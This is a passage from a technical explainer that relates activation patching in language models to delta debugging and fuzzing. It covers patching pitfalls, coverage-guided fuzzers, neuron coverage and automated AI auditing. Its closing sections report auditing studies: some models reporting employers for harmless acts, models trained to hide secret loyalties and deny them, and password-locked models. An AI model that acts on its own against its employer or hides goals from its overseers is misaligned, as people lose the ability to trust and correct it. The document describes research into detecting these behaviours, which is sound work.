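GCC either crashes or it doesn't, while a patched model usually gives an answer somewhere between the two originals. Researchers therefore need a scale. The usual measure starts from the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Suppose it is 3 on the Colosseum prompt, which makes "Rome" about 20 times as likely as "Paris". On the Louvre prompt it is −1, so "Paris" is nearly three times as likely. The analyst now runs the Louvre prompt with one layer's output taken from the Colosseum run, and the difference rises to 2. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices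 of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define the normalised score as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75.

The "clean" run is the one that shows the behaviour of interest, and the "corrupted" run is the one on the altered prompt. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. This layer's output alone therefore restored three quarters of the preference for "Rome".

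### Two directions

The example that gave 0.75 used denoising, Heimersheim and Nanda's term for copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. Denoising tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run and patching corrupted activations into the clean run can give different results. Suppose component C receives input from components A and B. In the clean run all three are on, in the corrupted run all three are off, and only C affects the output. If C needs both inputs (an AND circuit), switching on A in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still off, but switching off A in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the inputs (an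 OR circuit), the results reverse.

| Replaced component | AND, denoising | AND, noising | OR, denoising | OR, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | No effect | Breaks the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | No effect |
| C | Restores the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |

Noising therefore finds every part of an AND circuit, and denoising finds every part of an OR circuit. Denoising an AND circuit or noising an OR circuit finds only C. (In describing the OR case, Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" where "noising" is correct.) An analyst who doesn't know the circuit's structure should patch in both directions.

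Denoising can also make earlier components seem unimportant. A late component's clean activation was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so restoring that activation alone can restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron is enough, so the head seems to do nothing. Zeller's table shows the same pattern. When the runs stop late, a single pointer accounts for the crash, even though the "plus" node was needed to produce that pointer.

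An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component. Path patching delivers the replaced value to only one of them and leaves the others as they were. It can distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and boosts or partly cancels its effect. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

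### Making the search affordable

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each combination of prompt and component, so 100 prompts and 10,000 components require a million runs. Attribution patching estimates the results of these runs instead. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that the method is a linear approximation. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes with that activation. Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation per prompt provide estimates for all the components.

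The estimate is poor where the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose an activation is 1 in one run and 3 in the other, and the output score rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. The gradient at 1 predicts a change of 2, but real patching produces a change of 1. A variant called EAP-IG averages gradients taken at several points between the two runs. Here half of the points would have a slope of 1 and half a slope of 0, so the average slope of 0.5 predicts the correct change of 1. It is sensible to use the approximation to shortlist components and then patch those exactly.

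*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents a search that is closer to delta debugging. The search starts at the model's output and replaces one incoming connection at a time with its value from a corrupted run. It keeps the connections that matter, then does the same for the components they come from. Delta debugging can be faster when most of the differences are irrelevant, because it begins by testing half of them together.

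### Choosing the prompts, the measure and the size of the patch

Zhang and Nanda compared common ways of patching and found that different methods often point to different parts of the same model. Much of their work used unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand how the model does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name and steer later heads, called name movers, away from it, so the name movers copy the other name.

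An analyst can corrupt a prompt by swapping one name for another or by adding random numbers to the model's representation of the name. On factual questions, random numbers made the middle layers of the larger GPT-2 XL look two to five times as important as swapping did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that this is partly because random numbers put the model in states it never reaches on real text. On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. Swapping a name kept this pattern but moved it to the other name, while adding random numbers split the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers gave a normalised score of 1.04 with swapped names and only 0.49 with random numbers. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from random corruption are generally false, but they recommend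 swapping wherever a suitable replacement exists.

The position of the swap matters too. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all three with almost every technique. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration because such changes show what each component tracks. To confirm a hypothesis, an analyst should vary everything the hypothesised circuit is supposed to handle.

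Probability can be a misleading measure of a patch's effect because it responds unevenly to changes in logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability therefore identified only one of the two heads known to push against the correct name, while measuring the logit difference identified both.

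The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name gives a difference of 0. With the values from the earlier example, the normalised score is then (0 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.25, although the patch restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem, because the logit for the right answer will not have risen.

The remaining choice is how much of the state to replace. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces, such as everything the model has computed up to a given layer at one token, and then moving to single heads or neurons. Patching several neighbouring layers together can exaggerate how concentrated a function is. Zhang and Nanda patched five layers at a time and found a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects, while patching single layers produced only a weak peak.

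### Components that stand in for one another

Some components do little until another stops working. When researchers disable a name mover in GPT-2 Small, a backup head starts copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an OR circuit and cite work in which such backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the correct name's logit and a backup replaces 1.4 of it, disabling the head lowers the logit by only 0.6, less than a third of the head's actual contribution.

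The analyst can compare the head's direct contribution to the output in a normal run with the loss when the head is disabled. A large gap suggests that something compensated. The analyst can also save the activations of later heads in the patched run, because a backup will be more active there than in the normal run. Disabling the head and the suspected backup together then shows their joint contribution.

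A program with redundant code behaves similarly. If either of two checks can reject a serial number, removing one leaves the program working as before. But the second check does the same thing on every run, and anyone who reads the code can find it. A backup head's weights are also fixed, but nobody can yet tell from them that it will take over when another head is removed.

### Patches that create a route of their own

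An analyst can also change a component's activations along only one direction. This is attractive because many features seem to correspond to directions rather than to whole components. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can have the expected effect even when the model does not normally use that direction.

They illustrate this with a small network that reads a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so normally only the third contributes and the output equals x. Suppose an analyst saves a run with x = 5 and patches it into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction in which the first two values rise and fall together. Their sum changes from 1 to 5 while their difference stays at 1, so the first value becomes 3 and the second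 becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had been patched successfully. But the patch did not change the third value, which carries x to the output, and it set the second value to 2, which no input can produce.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They looked for the place where the model records which of the two names comes first, by having an optimiser search for the direction that most changed the answer when patched. In the MLP layer they examined, patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, had almost no effect and slightly strengthened the preference. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's own output weights multiply to zero. If the direction had really carried the information, this should hardly have mattered, but the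 effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the running total that each layer adds to passed the same test, with its effect changing only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

A direction can have a larger effect than the whole component without being an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than patching everything at its location, which scored 123.6%. Checking the size of the change does not identify illusions either, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs. Removing the inert part of the direction is a better check. Wu and colleagues have replied to Makelov and colleagues that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. They may be right for someone who only wants to steer the model, but an analyst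 who wants to know how the model ordinarily reaches its answer needs the stricter test.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, editing that place should be a good way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They corrupted the subject of each sentence with random numbers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored a group of layers. Then they edited one layer's weights to make the model state something false, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

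Edits worked no better where patching had located the fact. The correlation between patching results and edit success was −0.13 at one commonly edited layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

The editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, which may have left little for patching results to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and other editing methods. In these experiments the choice of layer explained much less, but patching results still added at most 3.2 percentage points to what it explained. They conclude that patching shows where information about the fact travels during a run, which may not be the best place to intervene. Makelov and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which is that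 edits of this type are roughly equivalent to patches along one direction, so they too can work by opening a route that the model does not normally use.

In Cleve and Zeller's sorting program, too, a cause of the failure isn't necessarily a good place for a repair. But a programmer who finds the faulty line can see that it is faulty, whereas a successful edit to a network doesn't prove that the editor found where the fact was stored.

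### Testing whether a circuit is right

Researchers often combine patching results into a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they think produces a behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace everything outside it with fixed or corrupted activations and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods across four tasks and five models. Attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to switch off did well. In a separate comparison of methods for locating particular variables, the best was the kind of optimised search for directions that Makelov and colleagues warn about. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks, did no better than ordinary neurons.

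Later work improved scores mainly by discarding unreliable findings. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, resampled the prompts and kept only connections whose estimated importance was consistent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that such filters, and combinations of several methods, were particularly effective across the entries. An analyst without this software can do something similar by repeating a patching experiment on new prompts.

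A high faithfulness score can be misleading. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that the choice of how to replace everything outside the circuit can change the score enough to reverse the ranking of methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, producing 1,680 circuits. Even among circuits of the same size from the same method, the score sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one, judged by behaviour on new data. A circuit can also match the full model's performance while missing half of the components that help, if it leaves out the components that push against the right answer.

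*MechRL* (2026) uses three checks that would catch many such errors. The circuit should contain any components that people previously identified, disabling it in the full model should destroy the behaviour, and a random set with the same number of connections should do much worse than the circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that researchers should test new families of prompts and patch unrelated states as a control.

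Testing on new prompts is especially important because a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts that produced it. A circuit for "John and Mary" sentences may fail when the sentence has three names or the names come in a different order, and the original experiment does not show this. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the best circuit depends on both the prompts and the scoring method.

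### How far the likeness with delta debugging goes

The two methods are most alike in what they can detect. Both trace the difference between two runs and miss whatever the runs share. Zeller's search can isolate a variable only if it exists in both runs with different values. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish the two people, but will miss components that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

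The biggest practical difference is that a patched network rarely gives an unresolved result. When a bad pointer crashes GCC, the algorithm discards that test. A network accepts any activations of the right size and always produces an output, so patching is easier to run, but its results are harder to trust because even a patch that wrecks the model receives a score. An analyst could partly filter out such patches by counting a run only if the model still assigns most of the probability to the two candidate answers.

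Delta debugging stops once it isolates one cause, because one is often enough to find a bug. If either of two wrong values would crash a program, the algorithm reports only the one it isolates first. Circuit analysis aims to find all the parts of the network that produce a behavior, so an analyst who stopped at the first sufficient patch would learn very little.

Zeller warned that delta debugging works badly on numerical and cryptographic programs, where a large part of the state decides the outcome and the search may run many tests without narrowing the difference. Neural networks are numerical programs, and their behaviour often depends on many small contributions. This is probably why researchers measure each component's share and accept a circuit that recovers, say, 90% of the behaviour, rather than looking for a single decisive value. *DelBugV* (2023) applies delta debugging to neural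 networks to help engineers debug the programs that check networks for safety properties. When a network triggers a bug in such a program, DelBugV shrinks the network.

Both methods need a pair of runs that behave differently. In a password-locked model, patching between runs of the same prompt with and without the password could show where the lock operates, but the analyst must already know the password to create those runs.

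## Searching for revealing inputs

Delta debugging and activation patching both start from an input that already shows the behaviour. If no such input is known, an analyst has to search for one. In software the standard method is fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. The idea came from an incident during a storm in the late 1980s, when rain on a telephone line added stray characters to the commands a computer scientist was typing to a distant machine. Line noise was normal, but he was surprised that it crashed ordinary programs.

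### Random characters

For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) wrote a program called fuzz that prints random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard programs on several versions of the Unix operating system. On each of the six versions they tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung (stopped responding). Only crashes and hangs counted as failures. A program that printed a wrong answer passed, because checking the answer would have required someone to work out what each program should do with random input.

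Three decades later, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the test. This time 9 of 74 programs failed on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). These rates are lower than the original ones, but higher than the 9% the group found on Linux in 1995 and the 7% on macOS in 2006. The increase may not mean that the software got worse, because the new tests were harder. They used inputs of up to about 100 megabytes, compared with 100 kilobytes in the earlier studies, and nine programs failed only on inputs above the old limit. Very small inputs also caused failures. For example, Bison, a widely used programming tool, hung on a file containing a single carriage return.

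Most programs check the form of their input first and reject anything malformed, so random characters often fail to reach the rest of the code. In 1995 the group sent random data to programs that draw windows on the screen, and most of it got no further than the code that checks incoming messages. As the researchers made the messages closer to valid, the tests reached deeper into the programs and found more bugs.

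### Letting the program guide the search

Modern fuzzers get past such checks by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. AFL++, a popular free fuzzer, works roughly as follows.

1. The analyst supplies a few seed inputs, usually small valid files along with some odd ones, such as an empty file.
2. A special compiler builds the program with extra instructions that record which basic blocks run. (A basic block is a stretch of code with no jumps into or out of its middle.) Adding these instructions is called instrumentation.
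3. The fuzzer picks a saved input and mutates it by flipping bits, overwriting bytes, or deleting and repeating chunks.
4. It runs the program on the result.
5. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer stores the input for the analyst. If the input reached a block that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the saved inputs.
6. It returns to step 3.

Most mutated inputs trigger no new behavior in the program, and the fuzzer discards them. It mutates the few it keeps again, so the search can get past the program's checks one at a time without anyone specifying them.

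The small program with the hidden branch computes 3x + 7 and compares the result with 1,000,000,000. Blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion runs on average, which takes five days at 10,000 runs a second. Coverage does not help at first, because every wrong x leads to the same "OK" and gives the fuzzer no basis for keeping one wrong guess over another.

But the compiler can split the comparison of two 32-bit numbers into four comparisons, one byte at a time, without changing the outcome. Written lowest byte first, 1,000,000,000 is 0, 202, 154 and 59. Each successful comparison now leads to a new block, so the fuzzer saves every input that gets one byte further. Starting from x = 5, the search goes like this.

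| Byte of 3x + 7 that must match | Byte of x that the fuzzer finds | x so far | 3x + 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, 0 | 83 | 83 | 256 |
| Second, 202 | 67 | 17,235 | 51,712 |
| Third, 154 | 222 | 14,566,227 | 43,698,688 |
| Highest, 59 | 19 | 333,333,331 | 1,000,000,000 |

The order matters because multiplication and addition carry only from lower bytes to higher ones. Changing the second byte of x cannot change the lowest byte of the result, so what the fuzzer has already found stays correct. A random byte has a 1 in 256 chance of being correct, so each row takes 256 tries on average and the whole search takes 1,024, or a tenth of a second. That assumes the fuzzer always mutates the right byte. If it picks one of the four at random, the average rises to 4,096 tries, which is still under half a second.

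The trick fails when every byte of the compared value depends on every byte of the input, as with many checksums, because matching the first byte then helps little in matching the second. Some tools pass such comparisons to a constraint solver. AFL++ users can also supply a dictionary of words that the program recognises, so the fuzzer does not have to discover them letter by letter.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, fuzzed ten Linux utilities with both random characters and AFL++. They tested the standard version of each utility and a new one that agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had written from the manual. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 of them in the human-written versions. Random characters exposed 11 failures and AFL++ exposed 17, with four in common. Three of the seven that only random characters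 found were in the text viewer `less`, which AFL++ could not test because its setup did not provide a terminal. The other four are better evidence that fuzzing with random characters is still worthwhile, and it takes much less work to set up than AFL++. Several AFL++ runs kept reaching new code for days.

### Making silent errors visible

A memory error does not always cause a crash. Suppose a program reserves 8 bytes for a name and copies 9 bytes into them. The ninth byte overwrites whatever is next in memory. If the program never uses the overwritten value again, it still prints the correct result, and the fuzzer discards the input as uninteresting.

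Sanitizers are compiler additions that check for such errors while the program runs. AddressSanitizer, the best known, puts forbidden gaps around each block of memory and checks every read and write. When the ninth byte lands in a gap, the sanitizer stops the program and reports the line responsible. Other sanitizers look for arithmetic that overflows, or for values the program reads before setting them. The checks slow the program down, often by half or more, so a fuzzer with a sanitizer tries fewer inputs in the same time but detects more errors.

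A sanitizer still needs an input that triggers the error. The agents in Shafique and colleagues' study read the source code for suspicious operations, worked out what input would reach them, and ran that input under a checking tool. One such tool, Valgrind, reported more than 200 uses of uninitialized memory in their own version of `less`.

Fuzzers and sanitizers work without a description of what a program is for, because no program should read outside its own memory. This also limits what they can find. The agents' version of `less` accepted eleven command-line options that had no effect. Four rounds of auditing missed the mistake, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted the option. A fuzzer could not have found it either, because an option that does nothing doesn't make the program crash.

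Even hangs are not always clear-cut. Miller and colleagues ran a Rust version of ptx, an indexing program, for 34 hours on a 93-megabyte line of text. They counted this as a hang, although they estimated that the program was only very slow and would have finished after 155 hours.

### Code that runs without failing

Google has fuzzed open-source projects for free since 2016 through a service called OSS-Fuzz. In its fifth month, the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*, a post on Google's security blog). By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page listed a total of over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

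In August 2023 Google reported that the service still covered only about 30% of a project's code on average. A fuzzer can reach only the code called by its fuzz target, a short function that passes the generated input to one part of a project. Volunteers usually have to write these targets, so Google had a language model write them, run them and correct those that failed to compile. Coverage rose by between 1.5 and 31 percentage points across projects. In tinyxml2, a small library, the share of lines covered went from 38% to 69%.

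Google's later results include a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found it (The Hacker News, 2024). It also gave a more general reason why such bugs last so long: "line coverage is not a guarantee that a function is free of bugs."

For example, a line that computes an average by dividing a total by a count fails only if the count is zero. A fuzzer may run it on millions of inputs that all contain at least one item, and the coverage report will mark the line as covered after the first. Coverage guidance can make this worse. Once an input has reached the line, the guidance gives no further credit for reaching it with a different count, so it doesn't specifically steer the fuzzer toward zero.

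Executing a line of code many times can be weak evidence that it is correct if no run supplies the particular values that make it fail. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had executed the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic was describing its own product, but it says that it reported the flaw to FFmpeg's maintainers and that the flaw has been fixed.

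Such finds raise the question of whether language models will replace fuzzers. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, gives a partial answer. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and each team's system had to find and repair them without human help. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the software in the August 2025 final had 54 million lines and 70 planted flaws. Together, the teams found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), with an average repair time of 45 minutes. The final cost $359,000 in computing and language-model fees, or about $152 for each successful task.

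DARPA's results page gives different percentages, 86% found and 68% repaired. These match 54 and 43 out of 63, so DARPA may have left seven planted flaws out of the total. Both sets of percentages are far above the 37% and 25% from the semifinal a year earlier.

Atlantis, the system that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, is a fuzzer enhanced with language models, according to Team Atlanta's *Latest News & Coverage*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the second-placed team, Trail of Bits, also used fuzzing, while third-placed Theori relied mostly on language models and spent the least per repair. So a system can do well in the competition without much fuzzing.

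The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate that the teams found 77% of them. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and twelve in Java, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Nobody knows how many unplanted flaws there were in total, so the share found can't be calculated.

### Counting neurons

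A neural network does the same arithmetic on every input, so code coverage is useless for testing it, and researchers have looked for other things to count.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.25, on at least one test input. It reported that the standard test set for digit recognition, 10,000 images of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. This suggests that a large, standard test set may leave many neurons uncovered. On another task, a complete test set of files covered every neuron.

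*DeepXplore* also searched for new inputs, using gradients to adjust an input until several networks trained for the same task disagreed and idle neurons became active. If one of three networks classifies an image differently from the other two, at least one of the three is wrong, so an error can be detected without labeling the image.

Many refinements followed. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes six measures and provides a tool that computes them all. One of them, k-multisection coverage, records the range of values each neuron takes during training, divides it into k equal parts, and counts how many parts the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10, three tests with activations of 0.5, 3.2 and 3.9 reach two of the ten parts. Other measures, adapted from aircraft software testing,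 examine pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains one that checks whether a change of sign in one neuron has by itself changed the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) was, as far as its makers knew, the first coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks. It follows the same loop as AFL++ except at step 5, where it records a list of activations for each input and keeps the input if that list is far enough from every list already stored. It looks for failures that a program can detect automatically, such as a calculation that produces an invalid number or a compressed copy of a network that gives a different answer from the original.

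*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) states the argument for neuron coverage. Tests that execute more of a program's statements are more likely to find a fault, so by analogy, tests that activate more of a network's neurons are better.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this in 2020 in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took standard methods for making adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, and added a term that rewards activating a more varied set of neurons. The new test sets had higher coverage, but they exposed fewer errors, the images looked less natural, and the network's wrong answers were concentrated on fewer classes. This is a problem for coverage-guided testing, which relies on raising coverage to improve a test set, even if good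 test sets often have high coverage.

No test can find a bug on line 40 of a program without running line 40, so an unexecuted line is a definite gap in testing. Unlike such a bug, a network's mistake usually has no single location. It comes from the wrong balance among many neurons, which may all have been active many times in earlier tests. Suppose a small network fails only when neurons A and B are active together. One test that activates A and another that activates B can give 100% neuron coverage and miss the fault. Testing every combination would find it, but a layer of 100 neurons has about 10^30 on-off combinations.

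The simple measure has a further problem in language models, because a few pages of text would cover nearly every neuron. The model computes a new activation for each neuron at every token. If a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, and we assume for simplicity that its activity on each token is independent, the chance that it is active at least once in 1,000 tokens is 1 − 0.99^1000, or over 99.99%.

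Zhou and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), found that ordinary questions and attempts to get round a model's safety training produce clearly different coverage under more detailed measures. They used the difference to build a detector with an average accuracy above 90%. Such a detector can sort prompts into known kinds, much as a probe can. The result doesn't show that a test set with higher coverage finds more faults, which a fuzzer would need.

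### Building an input with gradients

An analyst can use gradients to calculate an input that excites a neuron instead of waiting to come across one. The method starts from some input, computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every number in it, moves each number a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats.

For example, a neuron might receive two numbers, p and q, and compute 2p − q − 1, replacing any negative result with 0. At p = 1 and q = 0 the activation is 1, and the gradient is 2 for p and −1 for q. A step of 0.1 times the gradient moves the input to p = 1.2 and q = −0.1, where the activation is 1.5. Every further step adds another 0.5, so the activation keeps growing unless the analyst limits the size of the input. If p² + q² may not exceed 1, the best input is about p = 0.89 and q = −0.45, with an activation of about 1.24. The analyst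 has learned, without a collection of examples, that the neuron responds most strongly when p is large and q is negative.

The search can get stuck at its starting point. At p = 0 and q = 0 the sum is −1, so the activation is 0 and stays 0 after any small change. The gradient is therefore zero and gives the search no direction to follow, just as the fuzzer had none before the compiler split the comparison. Analysts usually avoid this by having the search increase the sum itself, before the network sets negative values to 0.

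Images made in this way can correct a label based on top examples. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compared the two methods for neurons in an image classifier. The photographs that most excited one neuron showed baseballs, while the image built by gradient showed stripes. The photographs alone could not show whether the neuron responded to baseballs or to stripes, because a baseball's stitching contains stripes.

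Without restrictions, the search tends to produce images that look like noise to a person but still excite the neuron strongly. The effect is real, but these images may be a poor guide to how the neuron behaves on photographs. Researchers therefore penalise noisy images, or require the neuron to stay active when they shift or rotate the image slightly. These restrictions make the images easier to interpret, but they also build in some of the researchers' assumptions about what an image should look like.

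Text is harder to search than images because a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but no token is a small step from "cat" towards "dog". The usual method is to use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, run the model on each resulting prompt, and keep the best one. As in attribution patching, the gradient only approximates the effect of a replacement, because replacing a token is a large change.

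### Agents that hold the conversation

An analyst who wants to know whether a model deceives its users has no single neuron to excite. Deception may also appear only in long conversations, which people are slow to hold and read. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses language models to do both.

A researcher first writes seed instructions in ordinary language, each describing a situation to test, such as the model working for a company and finding evidence of fraud. For each seed, a language model called the auditor plans the scenario and plays everyone in it except the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's instructions and the user's messages, and when the target calls a tool, such as one for sending email, the auditor makes up the result. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. When the conversation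 ends, another language model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception and flattery. Researchers then read the transcripts with the worst scores.

Anthropic's first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored best overall on avoiding misaligned behaviour. In some scenarios, the target discovered wrongdoing by its employer and could report it. Some models tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seemed to respond more to the outline of a whistleblowing story than to any harm in it.

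Petri takes a scenario and scores many behaviours, while Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, takes one behaviour, generates many scenarios for it, and reports how often the behaviour appears. Anthropic compared judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, so the two mostly ranked the transcripts alike. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added more scenarios and a filter for auditor messages that look like part of a test.

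Petri's loop is like a fuzzer's, with seeds, variation, and a return to saved states, but it makes far fewer tries. Its first trial covered 1,554 pairs of seed and model, while OSS-Fuzz was already running about 116 million inputs a second in 2017. Each of Petri's tries has to be a much better guess, which is why a language model makes them.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests such agents on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it when asked. It compares how well an investigating agent does with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that use only prompts and answers, and the most effective of these had another language model write varied prompts for the target. Tools that look inside the target helped in some cases. Some tools that worked well when tested separately did not help the agent, perhaps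 because it used them poorly or discounted their results.

### What each try tells the searcher

Each fuzzing run shows, with almost no effort, whether the program failed and whether the input reached new code. The operating system reports crashes, and a sanitizer reports many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Inputs that reach new code can be used to generate more inputs. People who test language models have only weak versions of these signals.

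A judge's score is an opinion about a text. In the sugar example, someone still has to decide whether the model failed by reporting the company, overreacted to a badly written scenario, or acted sensibly on the facts it had. A judge can also miss a well-written lie, because the lie and the truth may look the same in the transcript. Two fuzzers that run the same input on the same build will nearly always agree on whether the program crashed, but two judges may score the same transcript differently, and one judge may give it different scores on different runs.

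The search is much more like fuzzing when testers have a signal they can check mechanically. *DeepXplore* used disagreement between networks as its signal, and *TensorFuzz* used invalid numbers. If an agent has access to a computer, testers can plant a file that it has no reason to open and log whether it does. Flattery and bad advice give no such signal, because they leave no trace except the text itself.

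The missing coverage signal may be the harder problem. Suppose an auditor has tried 200 conversations about fraud and the target behaved well in all of them. A fuzzer could detect that all 200 inputs ran the same blocks, and would favour any input that ran a new one. The auditor can vary the company, the crime or the tone, but has no measure of which change brought the target closer to behaving differently. The distance between activations used in *TensorFuzz* is one candidate, but almost any new text produces somewhat new activations, so the analyst has to choose how far away counts as new. The search keeps everything and wanders if this threshold is too low, and keeps nothing if it is too high. Nobody has shown a threshold at which distance from earlier activations reliably means that an input is close to producing a new behaviour, and Harel-Canada and colleagues' result is a reason to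 ask for that evidence before relying on one.

An auditor could find the password-locked model's three-token password one token at a time, as the fuzzer found the four bytes, if each correct token produced some visible change. That would take about 150,000 tries instead of up to 125 trillion. A compiler can add such intermediate changes to a program because the comparison is explicit in the code and can be replaced with four smaller ones that have the same outcome. With a network, the auditor has to hope that training produced some of them.

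## Adding random noise to a model's internals

Fuzzers and auditing agents search by changing the input. If no prompt brings out a hidden behaviour, an analyst who has the weights can instead keep the prompt fixed and add small random numbers to the model's weights or activations. The analyst runs the prompt many times, with new random numbers each time. Some researchers call this fuzzing, because it also tries many random variations in the hope that one produces something surprising.

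Adding noise to a model's internals is also called fuzzing, but it changes the model itself, whereas a software fuzzer changes only a program's inputs. Any crash a software fuzzer finds is therefore one that a user could also cause. The noised model's answers are evidence about the original model only if the noise left the relevant ability intact, and they don't show which prompt would bring out that ability without noise.

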